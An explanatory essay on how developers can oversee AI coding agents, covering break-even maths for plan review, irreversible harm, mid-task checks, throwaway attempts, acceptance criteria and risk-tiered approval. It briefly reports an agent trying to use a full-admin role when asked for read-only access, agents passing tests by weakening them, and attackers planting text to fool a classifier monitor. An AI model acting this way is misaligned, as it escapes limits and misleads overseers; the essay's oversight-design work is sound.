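With these values of *p* and *a*, a careful reader saves as much time as the review takes when a late error would need 80 minutes to deal with. On the large change, noticing one error in three is enough to make up for the review time. The professionals who reviewed the Copilot analysis plan caught 39% of its planted faults. Catching that share of errors on the large change would save 9.4 minutes, only slightly more than the review takes.

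Developers can time their own reviews and estimate *p* from past tasks, but *L* is harder to judge. It counts only human time, not the time an agent spends rewriting the code. In the session task, a developer who sees in the diff that the clock starts at login might lose 10 minutes, so an 8-minute plan review would save one minute on average. If the developer misses the error in the diff and it reaches customers, *L* could be several days.

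The rule leaves out one harm and one benefit of reviewing plans. A reviewer can make a good plan worse, as people did with the weekday alarm. Reading a plan can also help developers decide what they want, even if they find no error in it.

The same calculation works for the finished result, using the chance that the result is wrong, the chance that the reviewer notices, the loss if the faulty version goes into use, and the time the review takes. A good plan makes a wrong result less likely but doesn't rule it out. Abenhaïm's agent made 116 corrections to its code after 14 rounds of work on the spec. Doing both reviews saves less than the sum of what each would save alone, because some errors would be caught by either one.

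### Harm that nobody can undo

Some errors do damage that no later correction can repair. To include them, let *h* be the chance that the plan contains such a step, *e* the chance that the reviewer notices it, and *H* the loss, converted into minutes of work. Plan review then pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* + *h* × *e* × *H* > *a*.

Suppose one plan in 200 for changes like the session task includes clearing live customer records. The reviewer notices half of these steps, and each one that goes ahead causes 100 hours (6,000 minutes) of work. Review then saves an additional 0.005 × 0.5 × 6,000 = 15 minutes per plan on average. With the 3 minutes from illustration B, the total is 18 minutes, so the 8-minute review is worthwhile even for a small change.

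This term can outweigh the rest because *H* has no limit, while *L* is limited to the developer throwing the work away and starting again. For example, an agent tidying a folder can delete the only copy of a password file. A company may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, because it can survive many wasted afternoons but perhaps not the loss of a customer database.

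Experience is an unreliable way to estimate *h*. If one task in 200 leads to disaster, a developer has a 78% chance of completing 50 tasks without one, and could easily conclude that there is no risk.

When the agent decides on a harmful step only during the run, *e* is zero, so the check has to be on the action itself. There may be few enough of these actions for a person to review. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. A model made this estimate from single actions, and many of the irreversible ones were presumably things the user wanted, such as sending an email.

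### Checking partway through

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated the best times to pause an agent during a long task. They first watched eight people use existing agents for jobs such as booking a hotel. When something went wrong, most people looked at the final result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

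The researchers modelled this routine. Each step has some chance of success, and once a step fails, everything after it is wrong until somebody corrects it. Checks, searches and repeated steps take time. After a successful check, the user doesn't have to search the earlier steps again. A program works backwards from the end of the task and, for each possible starting point, finds the next check that gives the shortest expected time to finish.

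Suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of a ten-step task. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With an additional check after step 5, it redoes four. If the mistake is in step 9, the agent redoes two steps either way, so the extra check only narrows the search for the mistake to steps 6 to 10.

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent with planted errors. The tasks were online shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end.

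The additional checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time on average because people had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the additional checks and seven preferred a single check.

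The 13.54% is probably specific to this set-up. The comparison appears to cover only runs with an error, but at the success rates the researchers used, about a third of runs would have had none. Extra checks would mostly have slowed those runs down. But a real run can contain several errors, which would make the checks more useful.

Waiting for the agent took about 78% of the measured time. A developer would normally do other work during that time, and each check would interrupt it. The experiment shows that additional checks shorten the task, but it is weaker evidence that they save human attention, which the break-even rule is based on.

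The best number of checks also depends heavily on the agent. In a simulated 16-step task, it was best to check after nearly every step when each had a 70% chance of success or less, and only once, at the end, when each had a 99% chance. The success rates assumed in the experiment, 87.5% to 93% per step, were based on agents that newer ones now outperform. Better agents need fewer checks on the same task, but people also give them longer tasks. Even at 99% per step, an agent has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

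The model also assumes that users always recognise a wrong result when they check, but the eight people in the first study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. It accounts only for time, and Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible harm to future work. They suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

A check partway through can do better than a review of the plan because the reviewer sees real work, including mistakes that didn't exist when the agent wrote the plan. It can also do better than a review at the end because less of the work depends on any mistake. In the session task, a good time to check would be after the agent has written the renewal rule and before it builds the rest around it. The developer could shorten the limit to one minute, click around and see whether the clock restarts.

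### An attempt to throw away

A developer who can't judge a plan in advance can let the agent try the task first, without intending to keep the result. The developer looks at what the agent built and where it had trouble, and the agent writes a plan that takes this into account. The developer reviews the plan, and a fresh session carries it out.

Several programmers recommend something like this. In *Preferring throwaway code over design docs*, Willison endorses developer Doug Turnbull's method of building a prototype in a draft pull request, taking detailed notes, and discarding the prototype before building the real feature. Willison (2025) also quotes Geoffrey Litt, who has an agent attempt a big change in the background and reviews the result as a sketch, often without using it. In *The /prototype Skill*, Pocock describes a smaller attempt, in which his agent writes throwaway code without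 tests to answer one design question, such as what a screen should look like.

An attempt can expose a false assumption, such as the one about the mobile app, before the developer reviews the plan. It also gives the developer something to react to.

In the break-even rule, looking at an attempt makes the review longer but raises *d*, the chance of noticing an error. Suppose the reader in illustration C spends five more minutes looking at an attempt, and *d* rises from 0.15 to 0.6. The average saving grows from 3.6 minutes to 14.4, and the review now takes 13 minutes, so on average it saves slightly more time than it takes. These figures are also invented, and none of the programmers who recommend the method measured its effect.

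The objections are that a discarded attempt wastes money, may do damage and may be hard to abandon. Few teams would want to pay twice for a job as large as Abenhaïm's. Discarding an attempt doesn't restore live records it has cleared. A developer who sees a nearly working version may also keep patching it. Forsythe describes adding layers around a bad design in his own code because he had already put hours into it. Turnbull considers it a mark of seniority to be comfortable coding something two or three different ways.

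Developers can limit the first two problems by attempting only the uncertain part, setting a time limit and working on a copy with test data and no access to live systems. The time limit matters because one attempt can lead to many more. The blogger kjetiljd, who recommends the method, quotes an engineer who spent weeks following AI down dead ends and thought it might have been faster to think the problem through.

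Forsythe answers the concern about attachment by saying that code becomes disposable once an agent can regenerate it in minutes from a solid plan. It's plausible that people are less attached to code that took little effort, but they can also become attached to an idea, as one data scientist in the Copilot study did with the AI's output. It probably helps to decide before the attempt to discard the code and keep only the notes. Starting again may also help the agent. Anthropic advises users to clear the session after two failed corrections of the same problem and write a better prompt, because the failed approaches clutter the text the model reads.

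In research, a trial analysis should use made-up data or data set aside for exploration, because the researcher will remember which results looked promising even after deleting the analysis.

### Approving the criteria, then testing them

Developers don't have to choose between reading a full plan and reading a full diff. They can approve the acceptance criteria, let the agent work, and test the result against them. For the session task, these might be enough:

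- A user who clicks 20 minutes after login and again 40 minutes after login is still logged in.
- A user who clicks after 31 idle minutes gets the login page.
- A user whose session ends while filling in a form gets the text back after logging in again.

The same criteria are useful in both reviews. Before the work starts, the developer can look for a step in the plan that would restore the form. Afterwards, a person or a program can let a session expire and check whether the text comes back.

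The criteria are also quicker to read than most plans. In illustration B, an 8-minute review wasn't worthwhile because it saved only 3 minutes on average, but a 2-minute review of the criteria would be worthwhile if it caught the same errors. It would catch errors about what the application should do, but not a poor choice of database.

For larger features, Anthropic suggests having the agent interview the developer, including about unusual cases and trade-offs, before it writes the spec. The coding then starts in a fresh session. In Claude Code, the developer can also set a goal for the session. A separate evaluator checks the work against the goal after each turn, and the agent continues until it meets the goal or gets stuck. Anthropic considers giving the agent a way to check its own output the most valuable advice in its *Claude Code power user tips*. It doesn't support this with a comparison,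 but the advice makes sense because an agent can run a test hundreds of times without taking up any of the developer's time.

Criteria cover only what somebody thought to include. All three would still be met if the agent also rewrote the login page, so the developer still needs a limit on which files may change. An agent can also pass a test by weakening it, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests used for the final check.

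### Sending only the risky steps to a person

Another combination lets the agent do routine work without approval and stops it before actions that could do serious harm. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, divides actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility:

| Tier | Kind of action | What happens | Example from the session task |
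|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The agent proceeds | Edit the session setting in a working copy |
| Notify | Medium risk | The agent proceeds and an operator learns of it | Install the new version on a test server |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person | Clear the live session records |

The examples are invented, and where to draw the lines is a matter of judgment. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests a stricter baseline, in which agents may read without approval but even low-risk changes need one reviewer. For a coding agent that edits files all day, this baseline would cause the approval fatigue that the same guidance warns against.

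A reviewer who sees only the command can do little more than guess. AWS recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences. If nobody answers in time, the system should send the request to another reviewer or fall back to something safe, usually blocking the action.

Companies disagree about what should sort actions by risk. Cursor uses a small model for much of the sorting. Gomes and McPeak argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the command alone often doesn't reveal the risk, since whether a script is safe to run depends on what's in the file. Their classifier can therefore read the files before deciding. AWS argues that a language model shouldn't make the final decision if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could plant text there that causes it to classify a dangerous action as safe. AWS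 recommends that fixed rules make the decision, with a model as an optional extra.

Fixed rules and model review can be combined. The rules can block known dangers, such as any deletion in the live database, and the model can judge cases the rules don't cover. Cursor already handles many commands with lists of allowed actions and a restricted environment before using its classifier.

Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The agent often finds a safer way to continue after a block, so the user never learns of the block. These figures show that the system seldom interrupts people, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it lets through.

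Routing by risk also fails if users switch it off by giving blanket permission. AWS advises limiting each standing permission to a specific command or resource, but in practice people are less careful. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically, and that many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program. Such programs can do nearly anything, so auto mode now ignores such broad rules while it is on.

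### Size or risk?

Most of the planning advice that practitioners follow is based on the size of the task. Anthropic offers its one-sentence test for skipping the plan. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* advises teams to add a rule to the project's instruction file for when Codex should write a detailed plan. It reports that a similar planning file helped the agent work for over seven hours from one prompt. Agarwal and colleagues found that the practitioners they studied used specs selectively, mainly for new features.

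A task's size is a sensible guide to *p* and *L*, because a longer task has more places to go wrong and more work to redo if it does. But size is a poor guide to *H*. In one incident at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing data. The request fits in one sentence, so by the one-sentence test it needed no plan. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked it.

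The two rules give different advice for small risky jobs and large safe ones:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small task** | Rename a variable: skip the plan and look at the diff | Clear the session records: approve the exact action |
| **Large task** | Redesign an internal report: agree on criteria, check an early version and test the result | Move customers to a new payment system: do all of this, and approve each irreversible step |

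People can also misjudge how likely an agent is to fail. Zhou and colleagues found that participants expected to need fewer checks on tasks they considered easy, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents often made mistakes on those tasks. A task that is simple for a person may take an agent many steps on an awkward website. The agent's record on similar tasks is a better guide than how hard the task feels.

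Complex work sometimes gets less human involvement per action than simple work. In Anthropic's sample, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One reason is that approving every action becomes impractical as the number of actions grows, so long tasks need a few well-chosen checks instead.

A team can first list the risky actions that always need approval, then use the size of each remaining task to decide how much planning it needs. The team should revisit the size rule as agents improve, because a task that needed a plan last year may now go right without one. The list of risky actions should change much less, because a better agent may delete the wrong file less often, but the deletion is just as hard to undo.
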